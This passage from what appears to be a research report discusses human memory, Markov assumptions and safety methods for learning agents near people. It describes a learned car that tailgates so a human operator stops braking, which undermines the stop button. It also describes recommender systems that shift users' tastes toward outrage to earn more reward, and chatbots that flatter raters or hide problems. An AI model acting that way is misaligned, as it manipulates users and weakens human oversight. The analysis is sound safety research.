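Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggest that people need much less memory. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) ran an experiment to identify directly which strategies people use. Three simple strategies, always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, made up the majority, and all three require remembering at most the last round. A grim trigger player cooperates until someone defects, then defects in every later round. After the first round, the player only has to check whether both players cooperated in the previous one, because after any defection the player's own move in the previous round is always a defection.

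Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) point out in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that asking people to specify a strategy in advance may push them towards simple ones. They instead reanalysed 145,000 decisions that people made round by round in 12 experiments. One round of memory again described play well, and a check with two rounds supported using only one. But people's strategies were partly random. Defectors nearly always defected. Everyone else cooperated with a probability of about 0.9 if both players had cooperated in the last round, 0.3 if only one had, and 0.1 if neither had. These cooperators differed only in the first round, when "strong" ones cooperated about 90% of the time and "cautious" ones about 30%. Mixtures of these three types fitted the data better than any of about 10⁴⁶ combinations of strategies without this kind of randomness.

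Researchers disagree about the types. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heller and Tubul, 2023) grouped players by similarity and found five strategies close to the textbook ones, with some systematic deviations. Backhaus and Breitmoser warn that such grouping can produce types that do not exist. They simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, and the grouping method always produced at least three types of coin, even though all the coins were identical.

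This evidence doesn't prove that people forget everything before the previous round. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) notes that people often take more than one round into account, and explains why few analyses allow for this. One round has four possible outcomes and two rounds have 16, and a strategy must specify the probability of cooperating after each outcome. Laboratory games usually end at random. If each round has a one-in-four chance of being the last, a game lasts four rounds on average, which provides little data on 16 cases.

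Models that can use a longer history predict play better. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) trained a small recurrent network on sequences of nine rounds. Its mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard autoregressive model, which predicts each move from a weighted sum of recent ones. But the network was also more flexible in other ways, so its advantage does not measure how long people's memories are.

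Even if every person remembers only one round, an agent that does not know what type of person it is playing with needs a longer memory. A partner who defects in the first round could easily be a cautious cooperator, but one who has defected five times in a row against a cooperating agent is much more likely to be a defector.

### Years: norms and expectations

Over years, people absorb norms, learn new laws and form expectations of machines, partly in response to the machines themselves. Laboratory experiments are too short to observe these changes, but they may show the effects of people's earlier experience. Backhaus and Breitmoser found that the cooperators' strategies hardly varied with the rules and payoffs in the first half of a session but varied more in the second. One explanation they consider, from the economist Larry Samuelson, is that people first play the version of the game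 they know from earlier experience, then adapt.

A pedestrian from a town where cars always stop may step out in front of a car that won't stop. The car's state includes the pedestrian's position and speed, but not where the pedestrian learned to cross the road. During a single encounter, this background works like a fixed type that the car has to infer. Over years, the backgrounds of the whole population may change, and retraining on recent data can then account for the change.

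### From games to streets and conversations

These games leave out much of what guides people in daily life. In the four-option task, past payoffs were the only guide to the next choice, whereas a pedestrian can see the gap in the traffic and may rely on the past much less. Pedestrians also risk injury rather than points, and a frightening event may affect people's choices for longer than a low score does.

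In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has two possible moves and sees the other's move perfectly, so four outcomes describe everything that happened in a round. An exchange in a conversation has no such short list of outcomes, and a remark may refer to something said an hour earlier. The experiments show that people draw on trends, single events and how a partner treated them earlier, even in very simple settings. A designer cannot infer from these experiments how many steps a system should remember at a crossing or in a chat, and needs data from that setting.

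### Testing recorded data for the Markov property

In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the data have the Markov property.

The doorway trial from the previous section shows how the test works. The robot waited at 10% of meetings, and the person stepped in at 14% of them. For each meeting, an engineer calculates two prediction errors. The forward error is what the person did (1 for stepping in, 0 for holding back) minus the predicted 0.14. The backward error is what the robot did at the meeting before (1 for waiting, 0 for going) minus the predicted 0.1. If the person ignored the past, the two errors would be unrelated and their product would average zero. Because the person steps in half the time after the robot waited, the average is instead

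$$0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.14 = 0.036$$

Over 1,000 meetings, chance would typically shift this average by only about 0.003, so the engineer can confidently reject the Markov property. If the engineer adds the robot's last action to the state, the forward prediction becomes 0.5 or 0.1, depending on that action, and the average product falls to zero.

The general version uses the same product of errors. If the Markov property holds, then

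$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(S_{t+q}) - \mathbb{E}[g(S_{t+q}) \mid S_{t+q-1}, A_{t+q-1}]\big)\,\big(h(S_t, A_t) - \mathbb{E}[h(S_t, A_t) \mid S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}]\big)\Big] = 0$$

for all functions g and h and every gap q of two or more steps. At the doorway, g records whether the person stepped in, h records whether the robot waited, and q is 2.

Shi and colleagues estimate the forward and backward predictions with random forests, which average many decision trees. If the Markov property holds, the product averages zero as long as either prediction is correct, so an error in one prediction alone does not cause a false alarm. They calculate the average product for many randomly drawn functions and several gaps, and scale each average by the square root of the number of observations. The test statistic is the largest absolute value. They reject the Markov property if the statistic exceeds a threshold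 that it would rarely exceed if the property held, for example 5% of the time.

To estimate how many steps matter, they repeat the test with larger states, starting with the current step alone and adding one earlier step at a time. They stop at the first number of steps that the test does not reject, which is the estimated *order* of the process. The order includes the current step, so an order of four corresponds to K = 3 in the earlier notation.

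If the test rejects every history length up to a chosen maximum, researchers conclude that something relevant is probably hidden. They tried this on a standard puzzle in which an agent listens at two doors to find which one hides a tiger. The sounds are unreliable, so no fixed number of them settles the question. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports that with at least 100 recorded runs, the test rejected nearly every time for histories of up to seven steps. When the state included the tiger's position, the test rejected about as often as chance would predict. A person's hidden intent could produce the same pattern.

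Shi and colleagues also applied the test to eight weeks of hourly records of blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. The test rejected the Markov property for states that covered one, two or three hours, but not four. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) replaces the random forests with neural networks that generate possible next and previous states. Shi considers this later test more reliable because the original sometimes rejects too often. The later test also gives an order of four if the engineer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm at each step. At 1% it would stop at three hours or sooner, so the estimated order depends partly on that choice. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) estimates the order without a series of tests.

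For treatment, using more than one hour of history mattered more than the exact number of hours. Shi and colleagues used the records to learn insulin policies and estimated how well each would control blood glucose in patients whose data they had held back. The policy based on one hour scored −90.8, where zero would be perfect. Policies based on two to ten hours scored between −65.1 and −52.6, with no clear trend as the hours increased. The four-hour policy scored best.

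An engineer could run the same test on recordings of people around a robot, but the test assumes that the rules of the environment do not change over time. If workers slow down during a shift, their earlier speed indicates how late it is, and the test may reject the Markov property even though adding the time to the state would restore it. The test also assumes that the robot followed a fixed rule based on the current state, which excludes recordings of a robot that was still learning.

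Failing to reject the Markov property is weaker evidence than rejecting it, because there may have been too few recordings, especially when the state already covers many steps. Rare events are a particular problem for safety. If pedestrians avoid a car for months after a near-miss, recordings without a near-miss cannot reveal that effect.

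## Why safety guarantees fail when the history is left out

Suppose the engineer at the doorway never tests the trial data for the Markov property and plans with the average 14% chance that the person steps in. Using this average becomes dangerous when a safety limit depends on it.

### The doorway with a cost limit

A near miss occurs when the robot goes and the person steps in. The engineer sets a limit of 0.10 near misses per meeting, averaged over many meetings. The robot earns reward for getting through, so it should go as often as the limit allows.

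The memoryless model predicts near misses per meeting by multiplying the share of meetings at which the robot goes by 0.14. If the robot always goes, the prediction is 0.14, so the engineer rejects that policy. If it goes at a random 71% of meetings, the prediction is 0.10, which the limit allows. If it alternates between going and waiting, the prediction is 0.07, well inside the limit.

All three predictions are wrong. If the robot always goes, the person always remembers a go and steps in 10% of the time, so the true rate is 0.10 and the rejected policy meets the limit. If the robot alternates, every go follows a wait, and after a wait the person steps in half the time. The robot goes in half the meetings, so the true rate is 0.25, more than three times the prediction.

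For a robot that goes at random with probability p, the last meeting was a go with probability p and a wait with probability 1 − p. The person therefore steps in with probability 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p, and the near-miss rate is

$$p\,(0.5 - 0.4p) = 0.5p - 0.4p^2$$

At p = 0.71 this is about 0.153, just below the formula's maximum of 0.156 at p = 0.625. By relying on the model, the engineer has chosen a go-rate close to the worst possible one. Among these random policies, only those with p at or below 0.25, or with p = 1, meet the limit.

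A careful engineer would notice the excess, re-estimate the person's behaviour from the new data and choose a new go-rate. The table shows this procedure, starting from the original trial, in which the robot went 90% of the time.

| Round | Estimated chance that the person steps in | Highest go-rate the estimate allows | Predicted near misses | True near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.714 | 0.10 | 0.153 |
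| 2 | 0.214 | 0.467 | 0.10 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.319 | 0.10 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.269 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.255 | 0.10 | 0.101 |

The go-rate falls towards 0.25 and the robot breaks the limit in every round. Each time the robot waits more, the person steps in more, so the estimate is out of date as soon as the engineer acts on it. The procedure settles on a robot that waits at three meetings out of four and still has as many near misses per meeting as one that never waits.

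At that point the estimate is 0.40, which is correct for a robot that goes a quarter of the time, and this is also the highest go-rate that the estimate allows. The new data don't show that always going would be as safe. Kara and Yüksel discuss a general version of this outcome for several learners. They call it a subjective equilibrium because it may depend on each agent's modelling assumptions, and they leave open when such equilibria exist.

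An estimate that omits history holds only for the policy that produced the data. Kara notes that the imaginary Markov process a learner fits to such data also depends on that policy. Kara bounds the error of a learned value relative to this imaginary process, but adds that the bound does not determine the error relative to the real process, which depends on how quickly the influence of the past fades.

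### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation aims to keep every policy the agent uses during training, not only the final one, within its cost limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced it for a single agent in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017).

The algorithm needs recorded runs of the current policy π, a cost limit d and a step size δ. From the runs it estimates the *cost advantage* A(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π there. The cost of a new policy π′ then satisfies an exact identity:

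$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A(s,a)\big]$$

Here ρ with subscript π′ is the share of time the new policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted. Nobody has data on that before trying the new policy. The algorithm uses the old policy's visits instead and keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that the substitution does little harm. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and holds the average divergence below δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is then at most

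$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state.

This guarantee is loose even in a Markovian environment. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 1.3. A limit of 0.10 near misses per meeting corresponds to a discounted total of 1, so the bound allows more than twice the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound and notes that it loosens as the discount factor approaches 1, unless the step size also shrinks. Neither bound includes the error in estimating costs from a finite number of runs.

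*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* extends the method to teams. The agents update their policies one after another, in random order, and each one leaves room for the changes that earlier agents have already made. The central inequality says that agent i's cost of kind j under the new joint policy is at most

$$J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{KL}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

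Bars mark the new policies. L is the change in cost that agent i can estimate from old data and its own new policy. The sum adds up how much each agent's policy has changed, measured in the state where it changed most. If each agent keeps this total below its cost limit, every joint policy in the sequence meets every limit and the team's reward never falls.

The version that people run is weaker because it replaces the largest divergence with an average and simplifies the constraints. An update can therefore exceed the limit, and a recovery step then reduces the measured harm. *SafeDiSTL* adds that sampling error is another reason why these updates don't guarantee that every run stays within the limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that the algorithm takes a lot of computation and that its simpler companion, which penalizes harm, gives no hard guarantee. In simulations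 of robots whose body parts were separate agents, both algorithms soon brought measured harm to zero or nearly zero, but the algorithm being tested controlled every agent.

The proofs assume that the transition function, which includes the person's behaviour, stays the same when the policies change. This assumption fails at the doorway, where the person's chance of stepping in rises from 0.14 to 0.21 when the robot's go-rate falls from 0.90 to 0.71. The sum in the inequality does not cover this change, because the person is not one of the n learning agents.

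The memoryless robot sees the same state at every meeting, so the old and new policies have identical state distributions, and the model predicts no error from a difference between them. But the new policy changes how often the last meeting was a wait, which the state does not record.

The damage also depends on how the algorithm estimates the advantage. In the trial, a go causes 0.14 near misses on average and a wait causes none, so an algorithm that looks one meeting ahead estimates that going is more dangerous. But going also lowers the probability that the person steps in at the next meeting by 0.4. The robot will go at that meeting with probability 0.9, so at γ = 0.9 the discounted reduction in near misses is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324. A go therefore reduces expected near misses by about 0.18 overall. An algorithm that adds up the recorded near misses from all later meetings would detect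 this reduction and raise the go-rate, even without a memory. One that updates its estimates from one state to the next would lower the go-rate and cause more near misses.

Achiam and colleagues' bound can hold in the same way. If the state is the entire history, the environment is Markovian, and a policy that ignores the history is still a valid policy. The bound then applies if the algorithm estimates advantages from complete returns and computes ε over all histories instead of all states. The proof also requires every run to start from the same conditions, which researchers can arrange by resetting a simulator but not with a person who remembers earlier runs.

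### Shields

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) builds shields for teams of agents from a rough model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "two agents must never occupy the same square". These define a game in which the environment produces a situation and the shield responds with a joint action. Solving the game gives the *winning region*, the set of situations from which the shield can keep the team safe forever. During learning, the shield allows any joint action that keeps the team in this region and replaces any other with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible.

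A *centralised* shield monitors the whole team, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their *factored* shields each cover part of the map, and when an agent crosses from one part to another, both shields must permit the move. In two navigation tasks with four agents, a standard learning algorithm led to about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other over 20,000 training episodes, while adding factored shields reduced both counts to zero. Larger penalties for collisions worked less well. On two of the maps, agents trained with independent Q-learning gave up on reaching their targets to avoid the penalty.

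Later work relaxes the assumption that agents see everything. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent its own shield. In tests with two or three agents on grids of up to 5 × 5 squares, no agents collided, but the shields sometimes failed to output any action.

These shields guarantee that no sequence of events in the model leads to an unsafe state. The guarantee holds in the real world only if everything that can happen there is also possible in the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) guarantees safety only in a "compatible" environment, which must be a Markov decision process and satisfy the assumptions built into the shield.

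If two robots are about to collide, a centralised shield can make either of them stay where it is, but it cannot hold back a pedestrian. It must therefore find an action for the robots that is safe whatever the pedestrian does, which requires a model of what the pedestrian might do. If the model includes every possible move at every moment, the person's memory doesn't undermine the guarantee, because memory only affects which of those moves the person chooses. However, including every move makes the shield more cautious. At the doorway, the person may always step in, so a shield that forbids any near miss would make the robot wait forever.

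Designers avoid this by using probabilities, which makes history matter again. Suppose a shield blocks the robot from going whenever the chance of a near miss at that meeting exceeds 0.2. The memoryless estimate is 0.14, so the shield never blocks anything, even after a wait, when the true chance is 0.5. Adding the robot's last action to the model corrects the estimate, but then the shield blocks the robot from going after a single wait. The robot has to wait again, so the shield blocks it at the next meeting too, and at every meeting after that. The robot could make the person hold back only by going, which the shield no longer permits.

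Probabilistic shields have limitations even when their model is correct. Many block an action if it raises the probability of disaster by more than a chosen factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that these shields don't guarantee any overall level of safety, because several individually acceptable risks can add up to more than the limit. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a probability limit and allow every safe policy. In their counterexample, the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent is about to take the disastrous action in one state,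 the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other, so to guarantee the limit it must sometimes block a safe policy.

Heck and colleagues respond with shields that track the risk already taken. Such a shield can allow or block an action depending on what the agent did earlier, even though the environment itself is Markovian. Tracking past risk does not help with a person who remembers, because the shield still calculates each risk from the model's transition probabilities.

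In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues include people directly in the model. They start from a model, learned from virtual reality experiments, of how people walk along a path while avoiding obstacles and collecting targets. A person's state is their position and what they currently perceive. A formula turns the model's score for each movement into a probability. Where there is too little data or the scores conflict, they leave the choice open and treat it as an opponent's move. A verification program then looks for a robot strategy that keeps the probability of a crash within a set limit, however those open choices turn out.

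This protects the robot against gaps the designers know about, but it does not cover a person who has met the robot before, because neither position nor current perception records how the robot behaved last time. A pedestrian who steps aside in the recordings may stop doing so after a few days with a robot that always gives way. The model would still assign a probability to each movement instead of leaving the choice open to represent the uncertainty.

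### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

Control engineers can use *reachability analysis* for constraints that must hold at every moment. It starts from equations of motion, the controls available to the machine and a set of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind. It then works backwards from failures to find every state from which some disturbance could force a failure whatever the machine does. The machine is safe if it stays out of these states. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a version of this method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, that keeps small drones within limits such as a minimum and maximum altitude.

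A *barrier function* does a similar job with less computation. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The controller may choose only actions that keep h from falling too fast:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

If h starts positive and the inequality holds at every step, h never becomes negative. Kushwaha and colleagues mention work that combines functions like h with reinforcement learning to keep a robot's motors within their limits.

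Both methods use the Markov property when they calculate the next state from the current state, the machine's action and a disturbance. They don't need to know how likely each disturbance is, so a person's memory is harmless as long as the set of disturbances includes everything the person might do. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* notes that many of these methods need specific assumptions about the state space and the dynamics. When people are involved, the most important assumption is the size of the disturbance set.

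For example, a robot might have to stay at least one metre from a person, so that h is the distance between them minus one metre. They are four metres apart and approaching each other, so h is 3, and α is 0.5 for steps of one second. The inequality allows h to fall by 1.5 in the next second. People in the recordings never approached faster than 1 metre per second, so the robot may move forward by half a metre. But the robot startled this person earlier, and they now run towards an exit behind it at 3 metres per second. After one second the two are half a metre apart and h is −0.5. The calculation was correct for the people in the recordings, none of whom the robot had startled.

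A designer can enlarge the set until it includes running, which makes the robot slower, or try to predict when people will run. The set has to cover how people react to the new controller, which recordings made with a gentler robot may not show. This report covers methods for choosing such sets later, along with planning for a range of human responses.

### Judging a new policy from old data

Trying out a policy on people to see whether it is safe may itself be unsafe. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates how a new policy π would have performed from records of an old policy β. It needs the recorded events and the probability with which β chose each action, and β must sometimes take every action that π would take. The basic method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have produced more often. The weight of the first t steps of a run is

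$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid o_k)}{\beta(a_k \mid o_k)}$$

where o is what the agent observed. Multiplying each reward or cost by its weight and averaging over many runs gives an estimate with no systematic error.

The full product does not require the Markov property within a run, because it reweights entire histories. But it soon becomes enormous for a few runs and almost zero for the rest, so the estimate depends on a handful of records. Engineers often shorten the product, and the shortened version does require the Markov property.

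At the doorway, the engineer could use the trial to evaluate the policy that goes 71% of the time. Weighting each meeting on its own multiplies the trial's rate of 0.126 near misses by 0.71/0.9 and gives 0.10, the same wrong answer as before. Weighting each pair of consecutive meetings separates near misses after a go from near misses after a wait:

$$0.71 \times 0.71 \times 0.1 \;+\; 0.29 \times 0.71 \times 0.5 \approx 0.153$$

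This is the true rate, recovered from the original trial without putting anyone at risk. This is possible because the robot sometimes waited at random. If it had always gone, the records would contain no meeting after a wait.

Pairs are enough because this person remembers one meeting. If someone's behaviour depended on the last 20 meetings, the engineer would need records in which the robot happened to follow the new policy 20 times in a row. A robot that chooses at random, going 90% of the time, produces a particular alternating sequence of 20 actions about once in 29 billion attempts.

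People may also change from one episode to the next, which even the full product within each episode does not capture. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) deals with cases where earlier actions affect how well a policy works later. Its example is an agent that can walk or run. Suppose the records come from an agent that mostly ran, and the engineer estimates how well walking would have done at each point. Any trend in these estimates shows how walking's performance changes while the agent mostly runs, but the engineer wants to know how it changes while the agent walks. The proposed method estimates how performance changes from one episode to the next under the new policy, and uses that to predict the policy's future performance.

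Change that follows the calendar is easier to handle. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu and Tateno (2025) estimate how a recommendation policy will perform next month by using seasonal, weekly and holiday effects from past records, which will recur whatever the system recommends. But if shoppers are buying less because last month's recommendations annoyed them, calendar effects will not explain the decline, and a different policy might have avoided it.

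### When people interrupt the agents

A human operator with a stop button is often the last safeguard, but the operator's interruptions also affect the system, and the agents may learn from them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never intervenes. Both cars earn reward for travelling fast, so Bob's car learns to drive too close, even though this incurs a small penalty, because Adam then doesn't brake. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

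Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier defined safe interruptibility for a single agent. Roughly, the agent should learn the policy that would be best if the interruptions stopped. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this definition does not suit several learners, because they may never settle on a best policy. Their *dynamic* version concerns each learning step instead.

Let θ be the probability that an agent obeys when someone presses its button. Dynamic safe interruptibility has two conditions. The agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often, even as θ approaches 1. And, given the agents' current value tables Q, the state s and the action a that the learner records, the next table must not depend on θ:

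$$\Pr(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = \Pr(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t)$$

In other words, interruptions may change what the agents do, but not what they learn from a given experience.

*Joint-action learners*, which observe everyone's actions and keep a value for each combination, satisfy this if they explore enough and their learning rule does not use θ directly. Ordinary Q-learning qualifies. These learners satisfy it because an interruption affects the world only by changing someone's action. Given the state and all the actions, the next state and reward have the same probabilities whether an agent chose its action or an operator imposed it.

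An independent learner sees only its own action, so the same argument fails. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game for two agents, a and b. Each plays 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Agent b currently prefers 1 and tries a random action with probability ε. The operator's interruptions also make b play 1. When a plays 0, it earns the reward only if nobody interrupts b and b happens to explore and pick 0. The probability of this is

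$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta)$$

With ε = 0.2, that is 10% if there are no interruptions and 1% if θ = 0.9. Agent a sees the same state and takes the same action in both cases, but it learns a lower value for action 0 when the operator is interrupting b. Its estimate therefore depends on the operator's behaviour, just as the 0.14 depended on the robot's trial policy.

The remedy is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether anyone was interrupted, and to delete the interrupted steps from the data before learning. In the remaining steps, b followed its ordinary policy, so the chance of a match returns to 10% whatever θ is. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then satisfy both conditions. In the car example, Bob's car would no longer learn that staying close prevents braking, because its data would contain no braking at any distance. It would also have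 no data on what happens when the car in front brakes, so the penalty for driving too close would have to keep it at a safe distance.

Deleting data can be harmful. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that removing every step into and out of a state would make it look unreachable. Their proof covers a model in which each agent checks its stop button before choosing an action, but real operators also react to what they see happening. Suppose a supervisor at the doorway stops the robot 80% of the time when it sets off and the person starts to step in. In the trial, the person stepped in 14% of the times the robot set off. After the engineer deletes the interrupted meetings, that figure falls to about 3%, and the doorway looks much safer than it is because the supervisor stopped most of the meetings.

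An operator's decision to intervene can also depend on history. *GAINS* (2026), a method for robots that learn while a person can take over the controls, models each intervention as a random event whose probability depends on the current observation and the interaction so far. It lists fatigue among the reasons why people intervene inconsistently. A tired operator may let a risky movement pass without judging it safe, but a learner that treats the absence of an intervention as approval would count the movement as safe.

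### When the error is tolerable

A memoryless model is not always dangerous. Many deployed systems leave out most of the past, and the resulting error can be small enough to tolerate. The doorway example shows the conditions this requires.

One protection is slack, which means aiming for a stricter target than the actual limit. If the engineer had aimed for 0.035 near misses per meeting instead of 0.10, the estimate of 0.14 would have allowed a go-rate of 0.25, and the true near-miss rate would have been exactly 0.10. That margin of almost two thirds would have been just enough, but an engineer who did not know about the person's memory would have had no reason to choose it. Slack works when someone can estimate how strongly people might react to a change in the robot's behaviour.

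Small policy changes need less of it. If the robot moves from go-rate p to p′, the memoryless model still uses the person's response to p, and the true near-miss rate exceeds the prediction by

$$0.4\,p'\,(p - p')$$

A margin of 0.01 therefore covers any change of up to 0.025 in the go-rate, as long as the engineer estimates the person's behaviour again after each change. The 0.4 measures how strongly this person reacts to the robot's last action. If a person reacts abruptly, for example by refusing to use the doorway after one scare, a small change in policy may have a large effect.

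The starting point matters as much as the step size. When the go-rate rises, the expression is negative, so the model overestimates the danger. Under the procedure used in the table, a robot that starts at a go-rate of 0.10 moves to about 0.22, then 0.24, and approaches 0.25 from below without exceeding the limit. Small steps make matters worse for a robot that starts at 0.90, where it already exceeds the limit, because it has to pass through the most dangerous go-rates, around 0.625, and spends longer there if it moves slowly.

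Each new estimate also takes time. Measuring a 14% chance to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 4,800 meetings. A robot in a busy hospital corridor might collect these in a few weeks, if people there react alike. A household robot that meets the same person ten times a day would need 16 months for a single estimate, and the person would probably have changed by then.

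Fast replanning helps in a different way. A car that updates its plan ten times a second can respond to a running pedestrian without a model of why they are running, because their speed is already in the state. This works if the pedestrian's reaction becomes visible before it becomes dangerous and the car can still stop. It would not help at the doorway, because the robot and the person commit at the same moment.

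## How learning agents change the people around them

A robot that always goes through the doorway without waiting stays within the limit on near misses because the person, having just seen it go, usually holds back. The robot's behaviour has taught the person to give way, rather than the robot adapting to the person. This can happen wherever past interactions affect how people behave, because an agent that adds up rewards over time gains from changing people whenever the change increases later rewards.

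### Why changing someone can pay

Suppose an app recommends one item a day for two days, and its reward is the user's rating. At first the user rates an article 6 and an outrage video 3. If the user sees an outrage video on the first day, their tastes change, and on the second day they rate a video 10 and an article 2.

Serving the user's present tastes earns 6 + 6 = 12. Showing a video on both days earns 3 + 10 = 13, so an agent that maximises the total will show the videos. Judged by the tastes the user started with, the two videos are worth only 3 + 3 = 6, half as much as the articles. With a discount factor γ, changing the user pays when

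$$3 + 10\gamma > 6 + 6\gamma, \quad \text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The agent learns to use the user's tastes like any other part of its environment, even though this reward has no term for changing anyone. Leaving those tastes out of the agent's state does not prevent this, because a memoryless learner that compares complete two-day totals still finds that videos produce more reward. Adding them restores the Markov property, but a better human model can make the problem worse because it also improves the agent's predictions of when changing the user would increase its reward.

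### Whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this situation a formal model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward function of a person in that state. The transition function 𝒯 describes changes in both the outside world and the person, so a single action may change both.

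In the app example, the user considers one plan best before the change and another best after it. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Perfect knowledge of θ would not remove the ambiguity, because someone would still have to decide which θ to use to evaluate the policies.

Saying that a system influenced someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Here, the comparison is with an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on relative to inaction. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. In the app example, inaction means showing a plain feed in date order. This feed doesn't change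 the user's tastes, and the user would rate it 5 a day with either set of tastes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing a policy. The table applies them to the app.

| Standard | Whose tastes judge each day | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's on that day | Two videos | Rewards changing people if it pays later |
| Final | The user's at the end | Two videos | Ignores what the user wanted beforehand |
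| Initial | The user's at the start | Two articles | Entrenches early views and can still change people |
| Natural shift | Those the user would have had without the app | Two articles | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time | The user's on that day, with no change from the natural course allowed | Two articles | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | Today's, ignoring later days | Two articles | Limits ability and can still change people |
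| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the user could have, each comparing the result with inaction | The plain feed | Often allows only inaction |

The first two standards are close to current practice. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time uses something like the real-time standard, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Chatbot developers usually train on people's comparisons of finished answers, which resembles the final standard. An answer that flatters the rater or hides a problem can win such a comparison.

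The initial standard looks safer because the agent gains nothing from changing the preferences it is judged by, but the standard has two faults. First, if a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it will keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would later have questioned them. Second, an agent that follows the standard can change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He finds that he can't stand it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his former self would have approved.

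The natural-shift and constrained standards avoid some of this by comparing the person with how they would have developed without the system. That rules out much of the good a system could do, since language courses and therapy are meant to change people.

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious standard. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. Only the plain feed passes, because it is worth 10 to both the original and the changed user, and each alternative is worth less than that to one of them. Two articles are worth 4 to the changed user. Two videos are worth 6 to the original user, and one of each is worth 9.

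The changed user's preferences may deserve weight even though that user exists only if the app creates them. Suppose the item is a piano lesson instead of an outrage video. A beginner rates it 3, then comes to love the piano and rates it 10 a day later. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would now side with the changed user. Carroll and colleagues use a similar change of story to argue that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right standard, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

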